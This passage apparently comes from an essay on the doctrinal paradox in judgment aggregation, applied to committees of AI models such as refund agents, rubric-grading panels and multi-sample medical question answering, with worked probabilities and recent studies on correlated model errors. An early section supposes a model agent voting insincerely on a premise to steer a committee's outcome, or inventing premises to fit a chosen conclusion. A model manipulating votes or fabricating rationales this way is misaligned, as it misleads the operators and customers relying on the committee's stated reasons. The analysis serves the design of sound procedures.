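Suppose the panel multiplies the median productivity by the median employment to get a GDP of 2,756 billion. Expert 2 thinks this is far too low, because their honest estimate is 3,393 billion. If Expert 2 reports a productivity of 115 thousand instead of 87 thousand, the median productivity rises from 106 to 115 thousand and the panel's GDP rises to 2,990 billion. This brings the panel's GDP closer to Expert 2's estimate, but only because Expert 2 reported a productivity they believe is too high.

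Grossi and Pigozzi show how the same thing can happen with yes-or-no votes. In the contract case, Judge 2 believes that the contract was valid but not breached, and so disagrees with the premise-based verdict against the defendant. If Judge 2 instead votes that the contract was invalid, only Judge 1 still votes that it was valid, and the defendant wins. The court can then announce that there was no valid contract. This rationale is consistent, supported and operative on the recorded votes, even though two of the three judges privately believe that the contract was valid. The three tests use only the recorded votes, so they cannot detect that a judge voted insincerely.

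Dietrich and List distinguish between having an opportunity to manipulate and using it. Whether members use it depends on how much they know about the others' judgments, and on whether they care only about the outcome or also about being truthful. Agents that have debated a case may know which premise is one vote from failing. If a shop has told one of its agents to keep refunds low, that agent also has a motive. Even a model with no stake in the result, and so no motive, might settle on a conclusion first and then fill in premises that fit it, which would distort the count in much the same way without any plan to deceive.

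### The ways out

To avoid contradictions, a committee has to give up at least one of the conditions. Most proposals give up independence, and the others give up completeness or anonymity.

| Rule | Condition given up | Result in the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises, then deduce the conclusion | independence | contract, breach, liable |
| Vote in a fixed order: liability, contract, breach | independence | not liable, contract, therefore no breach |
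| Choose the consistent set closest to the members' sets | independence | a three-way tie |
| Require more than two-thirds for any finding | completeness | no view on any question |
| Let one judge decide | anonymity | whatever that judge accepts |

List and Pettit also consider letting the committee contradict itself or ignore what follows from its own judgments. They reject both options because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide action. Another option is to restrict which combinations of opinions can occur, perhaps by having the agents debate until their views line up.

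#### Voting on the premises

The premise-based procedure can overrule a conclusion that every member shares. Grossi and Pigozzi report an example from the economist Klaus Nehring, in which a defendant must pay damages only if there was a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the damage. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these premises. All three therefore think the defendant owes nothing, but each premise passes by two votes to one, so the court orders the defendant to pay.

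This cannot happen with two premises, because two majorities always share a member, who then accepts the conclusion. It can happen with three, and a committee of models that works through a long checklist would be more exposed. Nehring thinks the result is sometimes right. If the premises are independent matters of fact, the judges' votes on them already contain all the relevant information, so their agreement on the conclusion adds nothing. Nehring thinks unanimity should count for more when the members pursue a shared interest of their own than when they share responsibility for a decision about somebody else, as a refund committee does.

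The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness instead, because it leaves the committee with no view on the premises. List notes that both procedures hide the paradox even when the members' opinions have the pattern that causes it, because neither counts votes on every question. Designers of model panels can choose one of these procedures without realizing it. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, describe panels in which each evaluator reaches several component verdicts, a rule turns these into one overall vote, and the panel counts only the overall votes. They point out that taking a majority on each component and then applying the rule would generally be a different mechanism. If the operator keeps the component verdicts, it can at least check later whether the two mechanisms would have produced different decisions.

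#### Fixing the order of the questions

Under this approach, the committee votes on the questions one at a time. If the majority's answer conflicts with earlier decisions, the earlier decisions prevail. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order of the questions.

Grossi and Pigozzi illustrate this with three presidents who are considering action against a country that may have weapons of mass destruction. The first thinks the country has the weapons and favours action. The second thinks it has none but favours action anyway. The third thinks it has none and opposes action. The first and third also accept that they should act if and only if the country has the weapons. If the presidents vote first on whether the country has the weapons and then on this principle, they find that it has none and must conclude that they should not act. If they vote first on whether to act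 and then on the principle, they decide to act and must conclude that the country has the weapons, although two of the three believe it has none. In this second case, they deduce the supposed reason for acting from the decision to act.

#### Choosing the closest consistent set

Distance-based rules compare whole judgment sets instead of treating each question separately. The simplest one measures the distance between two sets by counting the propositions on which they disagree, then selects the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the members' sets. Grossi and Pigozzi apply it to the contract case.

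| Possible judgment of the court | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no contract, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three sets that tie are the judges' own, so the rule has excluded only the set that no judge holds. The court still needs a tie-breaker, which then decides the case. Choosing the complete set that the most judges share would not help either, since each set has one supporter.

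The method of counting is also open to dispute. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about liability only because they disagree about the breach, yet the table counts both differences. Grossi and Pigozzi describe an alternative by Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins, who count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. On this measure Judge 1 is one step away from each colleague, while Judges 2 and 3 are two steps apart. Judge 1's set then has the smallest total distance, 2, compared with 3, 3 and 4 for the other sets, so the defendant is liable. This breaks the tie and gives the same verdict as voting on the premises. But a court that used this measure would have to explain to the defendant why it was the right one.

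#### Requiring a larger majority

List and Pettit report that a committee voting on k propositions will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. For the three propositions in the contract case or the refund case, that means more than two-thirds. If more than two-thirds of the members accept each of three statements, fewer than a third reject each one. Even if no member rejects more than one, those who reject a statement make up less than the whole committee, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the three statements don't contradict each other.

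On a committee of three, a threshold of more than two-thirds requires unanimity. A larger committee can accept a proposition despite some dissent, but it may fail to draw obvious conclusions from what it accepts. Suppose nine agents consider the broken vase. Five accept both premises, two accept only the damage, and two accept only that the complaint was in time. Each premise passes with seven votes. Five agents support the refund and four oppose it. Neither side reaches the threshold, so the committee has no view on the refund, and its judgment set is not deductively closed.

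The shop could tell the committee to accept whatever follows from its findings. The customer would then get the refund because two premises were well supported, but the conclusion would no longer need the same majority as everything else. List and Pettit accept this as a possible rule, though it gives up systematicity. The rule still leaves many cases undecided, and a customer waiting for money can hardly tell an undecided committee from a refusal.

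#### Letting one member decide

A committee that adopts one fixed member's judgments is as consistent as that member. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which the chosen member decides only when the votes conflict, and the other members can appeal. Using a chair is close to the full version, but the chair usually considers the other agents' opinions before forming its own.

### Is independence the condition to drop?

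Dietrich and List regard universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality as hard to give up, and independence as more open to challenge. They ask why the panel's view on GDP should depend only on the experts' estimates of GDP, when their estimates of productivity and employment seem relevant too. Mongin, quoted by Grossi and Pigozzi, similarly argues that a group deciding whether to accept a statement should consider its members' reasons for accepting it as well as how many do. This objection is especially strong for anyone who wants a rationale, because under independence the committee settles the conclusion without using its own findings on the premises. If the two agree, it is because the members' opinions happened to line up.

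The case for keeping independence is that it guards against manipulation, both by the members and by whoever sets the questions. Mongin notes that independence stops the person setting the questions from changing the answer to one of them by adding or removing others. Without it, the wording of the premises can decide a case. In an example that Grossi and Pigozzi take from Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, the organiser replaces only the second premise, whether there was a breach, with the question of whether a valid contract and a breach are both present or both absent. Judge 1 says yes, since both are present, and the other two say no. The court finds that there was a valid contract and that the answer to the new question is no, which means there was no breach, so the defendant is not liable. Under the usual premises, the court would find the defendant liable.

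This is a serious drawback, but keeping independence protects the panel less than it seems to. By Theorem 3, a committee with connected questions can be safe from manipulation only if it gives up one of the four conditions that Dietrich and List consider hardest to drop. For instance, if the experts took the median on every question separately, nobody could gain by lying about any of them, but the panel would then publish three inconsistent numbers. A panel that has to explain its forecast is probably better off with a procedure that somebody could manipulate than with one that can produce contradictory forecasts even when everyone is honest.

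Voting on the premises also keeps part of the protection. The committee's view on each premise still depends only on the members' views on that premise, so a member cannot gain on one premise by lying about another. A member can still manipulate the conclusion by lying about a premise. The designer of a committee of models can reduce this risk by fixing the wording of the premises before any case arrives, and by asking the agents about each premise in a separate session that does not mention what depends on it. Unlike human judges, who know what the plaintiff is asking for, an agent that wanted a particular outcome would then have to guess which answer would favor it.

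A written refund policy supplies the premises for this procedure, but the panel has to choose its own, because each of its three variables can be calculated from the other two. If productivity and employment are the premises, the panel forecasts a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, although two of its three experts expect more. If employment and GDP are the premises, the GDP forecast is 2,900 billion euros, and productivity becomes about 111,500 euros per worker instead of 106,000. Both sets of figures are internally consistent, and Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear criterion for choosing between them in such a system.

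## A panel of model graders: how often the paradox strikes, and which procedure is more often right

A designer who fixes a committee's voting procedure in advance will want to know how often different procedures would lead to different decisions, and which procedure is more often right when they do. Both answers depend on how reliable the members are and whether they make the same mistakes. Grading is a good case to study because researchers already use panels of models as graders and have published a good deal about their errors.

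Suppose a company has three language models grade its customer-service chatbot's answers. The rubric has two criteria, accuracy and completeness, and an answer passes if and only if it meets both. The panel can vote on each criterion and deduce the grade from the results (the premise-based procedure), or it can vote only on whether the answer passes (the conclusion-based procedure).

### How often the votes conflict

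A grader can hold one of four opinions of an answer: that it is both accurate and complete, only accurate, only complete, or neither. With three graders, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of opinions. The paradox arises only in the pattern from the contract case, where one grader accepts both criteria, another accepts only accuracy, and the third accepts only completeness. The three graders can hold those opinions in six ways. If all four opinions are equally likely and the graders judge independently, the chance of the paradox is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

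List calculated that this figure rises with the size of the panel, to 21.6% with eleven members and towards 25% as the panel grows further. In a very large panel of this kind, each criterion wins a majority about half the time, so both do about a quarter of the time. But a majority almost never accepts both together, because each member has only a one-in-four chance of doing so.

Small changes in these probabilities can greatly change how often the paradox occurs in large panels, but they hardly matter in a panel of three. According to List, the paradox becomes almost certain as the panel grows if each member is more likely than not to accept accuracy, and more likely than not to accept completeness, but less likely than not to accept both. If any one of these three inequalities is reversed, the paradox becomes very rare in large panels. For example, suppose each member has a 26% chance of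 accepting both criteria, a 25% chance of accepting only the first, a 25% chance of accepting only the second, and a 24% chance of accepting neither. The chance of the paradox is then 9.8% with three members and 61% with 1,501. If the four probabilities are instead 24%, 27%, 25% and 24%, in the same order, the chance is 9.7% with three members but only 17% with 1,501, and it keeps falling as the panel grows.

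List assumes that all members have the same probabilities. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let the probabilities differ between members. They imagine an adversary who picks each member's tendencies from a permitted range to make the paradox as likely as possible, and each member then votes with some randomness. This suits language models quite well, since two models can share a blind spot even when their random variation is independent. As the number of members n grows, the highest likelihood the adversary can reach is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n (so a panel four times as large has about half the likelihood), or stays above some fixed positive level. The theorem covers any number of premises and any logical rule connecting them to the conclusion, but it describes only trends and gives no figure for a panel of three.

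### Which procedure is more often right

Graders equally likely to hold any of the four opinions would be useless. If they are better than chance, another of Condorcet's results, his jury theorem, gives a reason to have several of them. If an odd number of voters, at least three, judge one proposition independently, and each is right with the same probability p, above one half but below one, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters and 98.8% with eleven.

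Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, mention that the theorem can be extended to voters who differ in ability, as long as their average is above one half, and to voters who follow common opinion leaders to some extent, as long as the leaders' influence is not overwhelming. Their own paper applies the theorem to decisions with two premises, such as whether a university should give a candidate tenure when tenure requires being good at both teaching and research.

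The same calculation works for the chatbot's answers. Let each grader be right about each criterion with probability 0.8, independently of the other graders and of its own verdict on the other criterion. If an answer meets both criteria, the premise-based panel has to get two votes right, and it does so with probability 0.896² = 80.3%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each grader passes the answer only if it is right about both criteria, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

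0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 70.5%.

| The answer is | Premise-based verdict is right | Conclusion-based verdict is right | Chance of the paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate and complete | 80.3% | 70.5% | 9.8% |
| only accurate, or only complete | 90.7% | 93.1% | 2.5% |
| neither | 98.9% | 99.5% | 0.6% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, apart from rounding, because the procedures disagree only when the paradox occurs. In those cases the premise-based panel passes the answer and the conclusion-based panel fails it, so the choice between them depends on how likely an answer that produces the paradox is to deserve a pass.

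In a paradox on a panel of three, each criterion has two votes for it and one against. Suppose half of all answers are accurate, half are complete, and the two qualities are independent. If graders are right 80% of the time, an answer with a two-to-one vote on each criterion has an 80% chance of meeting each one and a 64% chance of meeting both, so the premise-based verdict is right in 64% of paradoxes. It would be the worse choice if the chance for each criterion fell below about 70.7%, because the answer would then meet both less than half the time. This would happen if the graders were right less than 70.7% of the time, or if they were still right 80% of the time but fewer than about 38% of answers met each criterion. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise conclude that voting on the premises is usually more accurate, but that voting on the conclusion tends to do better with small panels, weak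 members and a standard that few candidates meet.

The two mistakes may not be equally serious. The premise-based panel fails 19.7% of the answers that deserve to pass, compared with 29.5% for the conclusion-based panel, but it passes 9.3% of those that meet only one criterion, compared with 6.9%. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, prove that the premise-based procedure does better whenever the two error rates have equal weight, whatever the size of the panel and however competent its members. With unequal weights, either procedure can do better. If half the chatbot's answers were good and the other half missed exactly one criterion, the conclusion-based procedure would do less harm once a wrongly passed answer did more than four times as much harm as a wrongly failed one. That could easily be true of answers about drug doses, but probably not of answers about delivery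 times.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose an answer is accurate but incomplete, and the panel finds by majority that it is complete but inaccurate. The panel correctly fails it, but both of its findings are false. Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish reaching the right decision for the right reasons, with no mistake along the way, from reaching it for any reasons.

The premise-based panel correctly fails 90.7% of the answers that meet only one criterion, but it judges both criteria correctly for only 80.3% of them. For the other 10.4%, it misjudges at least one criterion but still fails the answer. The conclusion-based panel correctly fails 93.1% of these answers, but a majority of its graders judge both criteria correctly only 70.5% of the time. It is slightly more accurate only because some graders fail the answer for a wrong reason.

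If only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, the premise-based procedure can never do worse than the conclusion-based one. Whenever a majority of graders is right about both criteria, a majority is right about each one. The reverse does not hold, because the majorities for the two criteria can consist of different graders.

This matters to anyone who acts on the explanation as well as the grade. If the panel reports that the answer was inaccurate, its rationale is consistent, supported and operative, but the chatbot's developers will look for a factual error that isn't there. Bovens and Rabinowicz admit that the conclusion-based procedure still has a respectable defence on a reliabilist view, which holds that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method. Wherever that procedure is more often right, it may also be the better source of knowledge. That defence would satisfy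 a company that only wants to block bad answers, but it would not help the developers improve them.

### Larger panels and longer rubrics

Adding graders improves both procedures when each grader is right 80% of the time, but it can make the conclusion-based procedure worse when the graders are weaker. A grader who is right about each criterion with probability 0.65 passes a good answer with probability 0.65² ≈ 0.42. Each grader is therefore more likely to fail a good answer than to pass it, and the majority of a larger panel is even more likely to fail it. When the panel grows from three to eleven, its chance of passing a good answer falls from 38.5% to 29.8% under the conclusion-based procedure but rises from 51.6% to 72.5% under the premise-based procedure.

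The turning point is again the square root of one half, about 0.707, where p² = 0.5. List proves that if an answer meets both criteria, the chance of the paradox approaches 1 as the panel grows when each grader's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.707, and approaches 0 when it is higher. If the answer fails at least one criterion, the chance of the paradox approaches 0 in large panels and both procedures converge on the right verdict, the conclusion-based one faster. This is compatible with Condorcet's theorem, which requires voters to be right more than half the time about the proposition they vote on. Graders with accuracy between 0.5 and 0.707 meet this requirement on each criterion but not on whether a good answer passes.

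Longer rubrics require much more accurate graders. With k criteria, the turning point is the k-th root of one half, which is 0.79 for three criteria and 0.93 for ten. Even above that level, the paradox can be common in a small panel. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria and three graders are each right about each criterion 95% of the time. The premise-based panel passes the answer 93% of the time, but the conclusion-based panel passes it only 65% of the time, because each grader has ten chances to find a fault that isn't there. The paradox therefore occurs in 28% of such cases.

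Real rubrics can be longer than that. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models give legal advice, using a panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score them. Its 461 cases have on average almost fifteen expert-written rubric items each. The scores are averages over the items, so one wrongly marked item has little effect. If an answer had to meet every item, that one error could decide the result.

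### Models that make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the graders err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

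The individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. In two further sets of 1,000 items, the best single model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

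Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Even good judges should show some correlation, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, which would miss pairs that are easy for people but hard for models. Where people disagreed, some of the models' shared "errors" may also be defensible readings.

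Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied a task closer to pass-or-fail grading. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. This number is not comparable with Kohli's because it describes hidden scores that Li and Hai assume underlie the votes. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among three of them brought almost no improvement.

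Li and Hai also show that correlation sets a limit to what more voters can achieve. If all members are right with probability p and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, that is about 14%. A single member errs 20% of the time, and a very large independent panel would hardly err at all.

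Suppose the judgments of the company's three graders are correlated, so that they all hold the same opinion of an answer half the time and judge independently the other half. Each is still right about each criterion 80% of the time. For an answer that meets both criteria, the chance of the paradox falls from 9.8% to 4.9%, because graders who all agree cannot produce it. But the premise-based panel now passes the answer only 72.1% of the time instead of 80.3%, because when the graders all agree, the panel is no better than a single grader, who is right about both criteria only 64% of the time. Three perfect copies of one grader would never produce the paradox and would always share a consistent rationale, but that rationale would be wrong about at least one criterion 36% of the time.

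Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, find a similar effect in simulations. Their correlated panels split less often than independent ones, and unanimous errors can be more common than they would be if the advisers were independent. They point out that even a very good independent panel should often look divided. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. If a panel disagrees much less than expected, the questions may be easy, or its members may be making the same mistakes.

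Sasahara and colleagues note that correlation does not always reduce the number of splits. Differences in strictness could also make the paradox more common. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which decides each point of an answer by a majority of three models, found that some of its judges were systematically stricter than others, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strictest. A model that is strict about everything will tend to reject both criteria, which does not produce the paradox. But if one grader were strict about accuracy, another about completeness and the third about neither, their votes would produce the paradox whenever an answer was borderline on both criteria.

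### One request per criterion, or the whole rubric at once

The calculations also assume that a grader's verdict on one criterion doesn't affect its verdict on another. This assumption fails for people. A marker who likes an essay tends to score it highly on every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this effect in twelve models. Part of the study used 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam with five marking criteria. When a model gave all five marks in one reply, the marks rose and fell together more than the quality of the essays could explain. Asking about each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained human markers. The models differed more in severity, and two that agreed equally well with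 the human ranking of the essays could be up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

A halo makes the paradox rarer, because the paradox needs graders who accept one criterion and reject the other. Suppose each grader's two verdicts on an answer that meets both criteria have a correlation of 0.5. If the graders are otherwise as before, the chance of the paradox falls from 9.8% to 2.8%. The panel also passes more good answers, but a grader with a halo is more likely to mark an incomplete answer as complete because it is accurate. The panel will then report that the answer is complete, and its votes on the two criteria will agree with its verdict.

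Separate requests reduce the halo within each grader, but they do not seem to make graders err differently from one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, and people had already judged all of them. The models saw one criterion at a time in one set of runs and the whole rubric at once in another. Even with the whole rubric, they gave a verdict on each criterion, so this was not conclusion-based voting.

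Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three models with Jev, a system of a different design that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They selected 84 criteria-based judgments on which Jev was wrong and especially confident. When each request contained one criterion, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With the whole rubric, the share was 96.8%. These were extreme cases, and the human raters had often disagreed about them too. Across all of Jev's errors, the models repeated the wrong answer more often than independence would predict by a smaller margin, between about 9 and 34 percentage points depending on the set of texts. A panel of the judges was not reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

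Separate requests may still be worthwhile, although in these experiments they cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric at once. One reason is that a model can recognise something when asked about it directly, yet ignore it when giving a verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking models that could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. A panel of three gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting". Xu also asked individual models, in a fresh session, whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier ignored it.

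For those two models, the conclusion did not follow from a premise they would have accepted if asked. The conclusion-based procedure assumes that each member reasons correctly from its own premises, so it ignores their acceptance of that premise, which a vote on the premises could use. But splitting the question can introduce other errors. When Xu had models break the task into parts, they gave fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence but began to call some one-sided evidence conflicting.

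Voting on each criterion also exposes the panel to criteria that models judge badly. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading by rubric, reports a test with a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, meaning that most of the long-winded texts were missed. By Condorcet's theorem, majority voting makes accuracy worse when each grader is wrong more often than right. If three independent graders each caught 14% of the long-winded texts, their majority would catch only about 5%. An overall grade would hide this weakness, but separate verdicts let the company find it and reword the criterion or give it to a person.

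### Measuring the paradox in a real panel

No study seems to have directly measured how often the paradox occurs in a panel of models, so the figures of 9.4% and 9.8% are still calculations from simple assumptions. Liu and Xia explained in 2021 that a lack of data had held back research on real groups, since the classic examples come from courts and similar bodies, whose decisions are rare and often private. Panels of graders largely avoid this problem because they judge thousands of texts and can record every verdict.

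The verdicts that Rao and Callison-Burch recorded could be used to measure how often the paradox occurs. The same three models graded the same texts on the same criteria, and two of the sets, the chemistry answers and the health-related chatbot replies, use yes-or-no checklists. A researcher could pass an answer only if it meets every criterion on its checklist. The paradox then occurs whenever each criterion has at least two votes in its favour, but at least two graders each find at least one criterion unmet. The human labels would show which procedure gave the right verdict in those cases.

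To measure the effect of correlation, the researcher could shuffle each grader's verdicts among answers to the same question that have the same human labels, and count again. Moving a grader's whole set of verdicts from one answer to another would break the connection between graders but preserve each grader's halo. Shuffling the verdicts separately for each criterion would remove the halo as well. Comparing these two counts with the original would show how much each kind of dependence raises or lowers the rate.

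The result would depend heavily on the pass rule, since a rule that required only the two or three most important criteria would produce fewer paradoxes than one that required all of them. The recorded verdicts also show only the grade implied by each grader's views on the criteria. Xu's findings suggest that a model might answer differently if asked directly whether the text should pass, so a full test of the conclusion-based procedure would need a new run that asks this question.

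## A medical panel that agrees on the answer but not on the reasons

The model graders worked from a rubric, so their votes on the criteria showed what each grader accepted. Most panels have no rubric. Each member writes an answer and a paragraph explaining it, and the system counts only the answers. When all the answers match, the vote doesn't show whether the members' reasons conflict, and it is easy to assume that they also share a reason.

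*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The system takes eight samples from one small language model, each with an answer and a written rationale. If the samples disagree, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as all eight samples give the same answer, which often happens in the first round. The results reported here are for the main model, Qwen3-8B.

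| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among the unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. Vote counts cannot distinguish these from the correct ones, because all eight votes agreed in every case. Samples from one model tend to make the same mistakes, so Wang and colleagues looked for warning signs in the rationales instead.

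### Comparing the eight rationales

The hypothesis is that when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, its eight rationales cite the same medical mechanism. When the answer is a shared mistake, there is no real mechanism to cite, so each sample contains a different made-up justification.

To measure this, a fixed rule first extracts a closing claim from each rationale. It looks at the last five sentences and keeps up to three that contain a cue such as "therefore", "correct" or "most likely". If none does, it takes the final sentence. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then estimates the probability e_ij that claim i entails claim j. The panel's score is the average of

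min(e_ij, e_ji)

over all 28 pairs of rationales. The formula takes the smaller of the two probabilities because entailment can run in one direction only. "The patient has pneumococcal pneumonia" entails "the patient has pneumonia", but not the reverse, so the two claims do not amount to the same diagnosis. Wang and colleagues call the score "rationale semantic entropy", although a high value means that the rationales agree.

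The score only weakly distinguishes correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 58.7% of the time on MedQA and 61.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of the trouble may be that the score compares closing claims. In the paper's worked example, the extracted sentence just repeats the chosen option and calls it the most accurate description. Eight sentences like that entail one another whatever reasoning came before them. Wang and colleagues used closing claims because full rationales were too long for the entailment model and shared so much vocabulary that they all looked alike. But the resulting score measures agreement on the conclusion at least as much as on the premises. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller comparison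 that lines up all the claims in two explanations of the same answer and adds a penalty for every claim without a counterpart.

The hypothesis also has exceptions, including one in the same paper. A patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. All eight samples answer *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The right answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, because the patient fell ill in hospital. The samples share both the mistake and the reason for it, since all eight treat the infection as one caught outside hospital. Their rationale could be consistent, supported and operative and still be wrong.

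Different models, on the other hand, often seem to agree on an answer but share little of the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but only 8.8% of the medical concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Reasons that overlap little can still be compatible. One doctor may mention the patient's age and another the blood test, and each may agree with the other's point.

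### Challenging a unanimous answer

In the second check in *Unanimously Wrong*, the model receives the unanimous answer and writes two to four search queries for evidence against it. The system retrieves up to eight documents, and all eight samples answer again with these documents in their context. Their instructions are to re-examine the answer critically, but to change it only if the evidence warrants this. The "keep rate" is the share of samples that stay with the original answer, and the answer has flipped if it no longer wins a majority.

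Wang and colleagues also varied the prompt and the documents to find out what was causing the flips on MedQA.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers that flipped | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| critical | evidence against the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| critical | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| critical | unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| neutral | evidence against the answer | 12.0% | 3.6% |

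The content of the documents clearly affected the answers, while the critical tone had little effect. Across the three main question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. In the pneumonia case, the queries turned to infections caught in hospital, and all eight samples switched to the right answer. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers much more often, abandoning up to 54.2% of its wrong answers and up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

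On MedQA, about 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped under the probe, and so did about 27 of the 646 correct ones. About a third of the answers that flipped had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the answers. But most of the flipped answers had been right, and about 86 wrong answers did not flip, so the probe is more useful for deciding when to call a doctor than for correcting the panel. By combining the keep rate with the entailment score, Wang and colleagues could set a threshold at which the system answered about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and abstained on the rest. Of the answers it gave, 9.0% were wrong.

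### A unanimous decision without a supported rationale

Suppose a hospital's rule is to withhold a drug if it would damage the patient's kidneys, interact dangerously with another medicine or cause an allergic reaction. Eight samples all advise against the drug. Three mention the kidneys, three the other medicine and two the allergy.

Any one of these dangers entails the decision, so a rationale that cites it is consistent. No danger is mentioned in more than three samples, but a rationale that cites one may still have wider support, because the samples did not include a vote on each danger. A sample that mentions the kidneys may leave out the allergic reaction even if the model also expected it, because there was no need to mention it. Free text therefore records an incomplete judgment set, and a danger missing from a sample was not necessarily rejected.

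The hospital can find out by asking every sample about every danger. If all eight accept all three, the panel has three good reasons to withhold the drug. If each accepts only the danger it wrote about, the majority rejects the kidney damage by five to three, the interaction by five to three and the allergy by six to two. The panel is then unanimous about withholding the drug, but no reason for doing so has majority support. Voting on the premises would lead it to approve the drug. This reverses Nehring's example, in which three judges unanimously opposed damages but accepted every premise for them by majority. I would not want a hospital to give the drug on that basis, but a doctor should know that the eight samples did not all cite the same danger.

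The counter-evidence probe is close to the operative test, but it adds new evidence about the answer instead of removing a particular belief. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) altered the rationales themselves, in a question-answering system whose agents have separate roles. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, swapping a name in the rationale changed 41.0% of the judgments about whether the answer had support, but only 6.5% of the answers. Leaving the rationale out changed 2.0% of the answers. The agents may have had other good grounds for their answers, but if so, the answers didn't depend on the rationale.

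### Agreeing on results without agreeing on theory

Perhaps a panel can do without a fully shared reason, as courts often do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this practice in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle a case. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, using no more theory than the case requires. If they disagree about something abstract, they look for agreement on something more particular. Two judges might both hold that a landlord must repair the heating because the lease promises a heated flat, even if one thinks contracts bind people because they consented and the other because contracts are useful. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996) gives reasoning by analogy as an example, and suggests that such agreements also matter far outside the law,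 including in democratic discussion.

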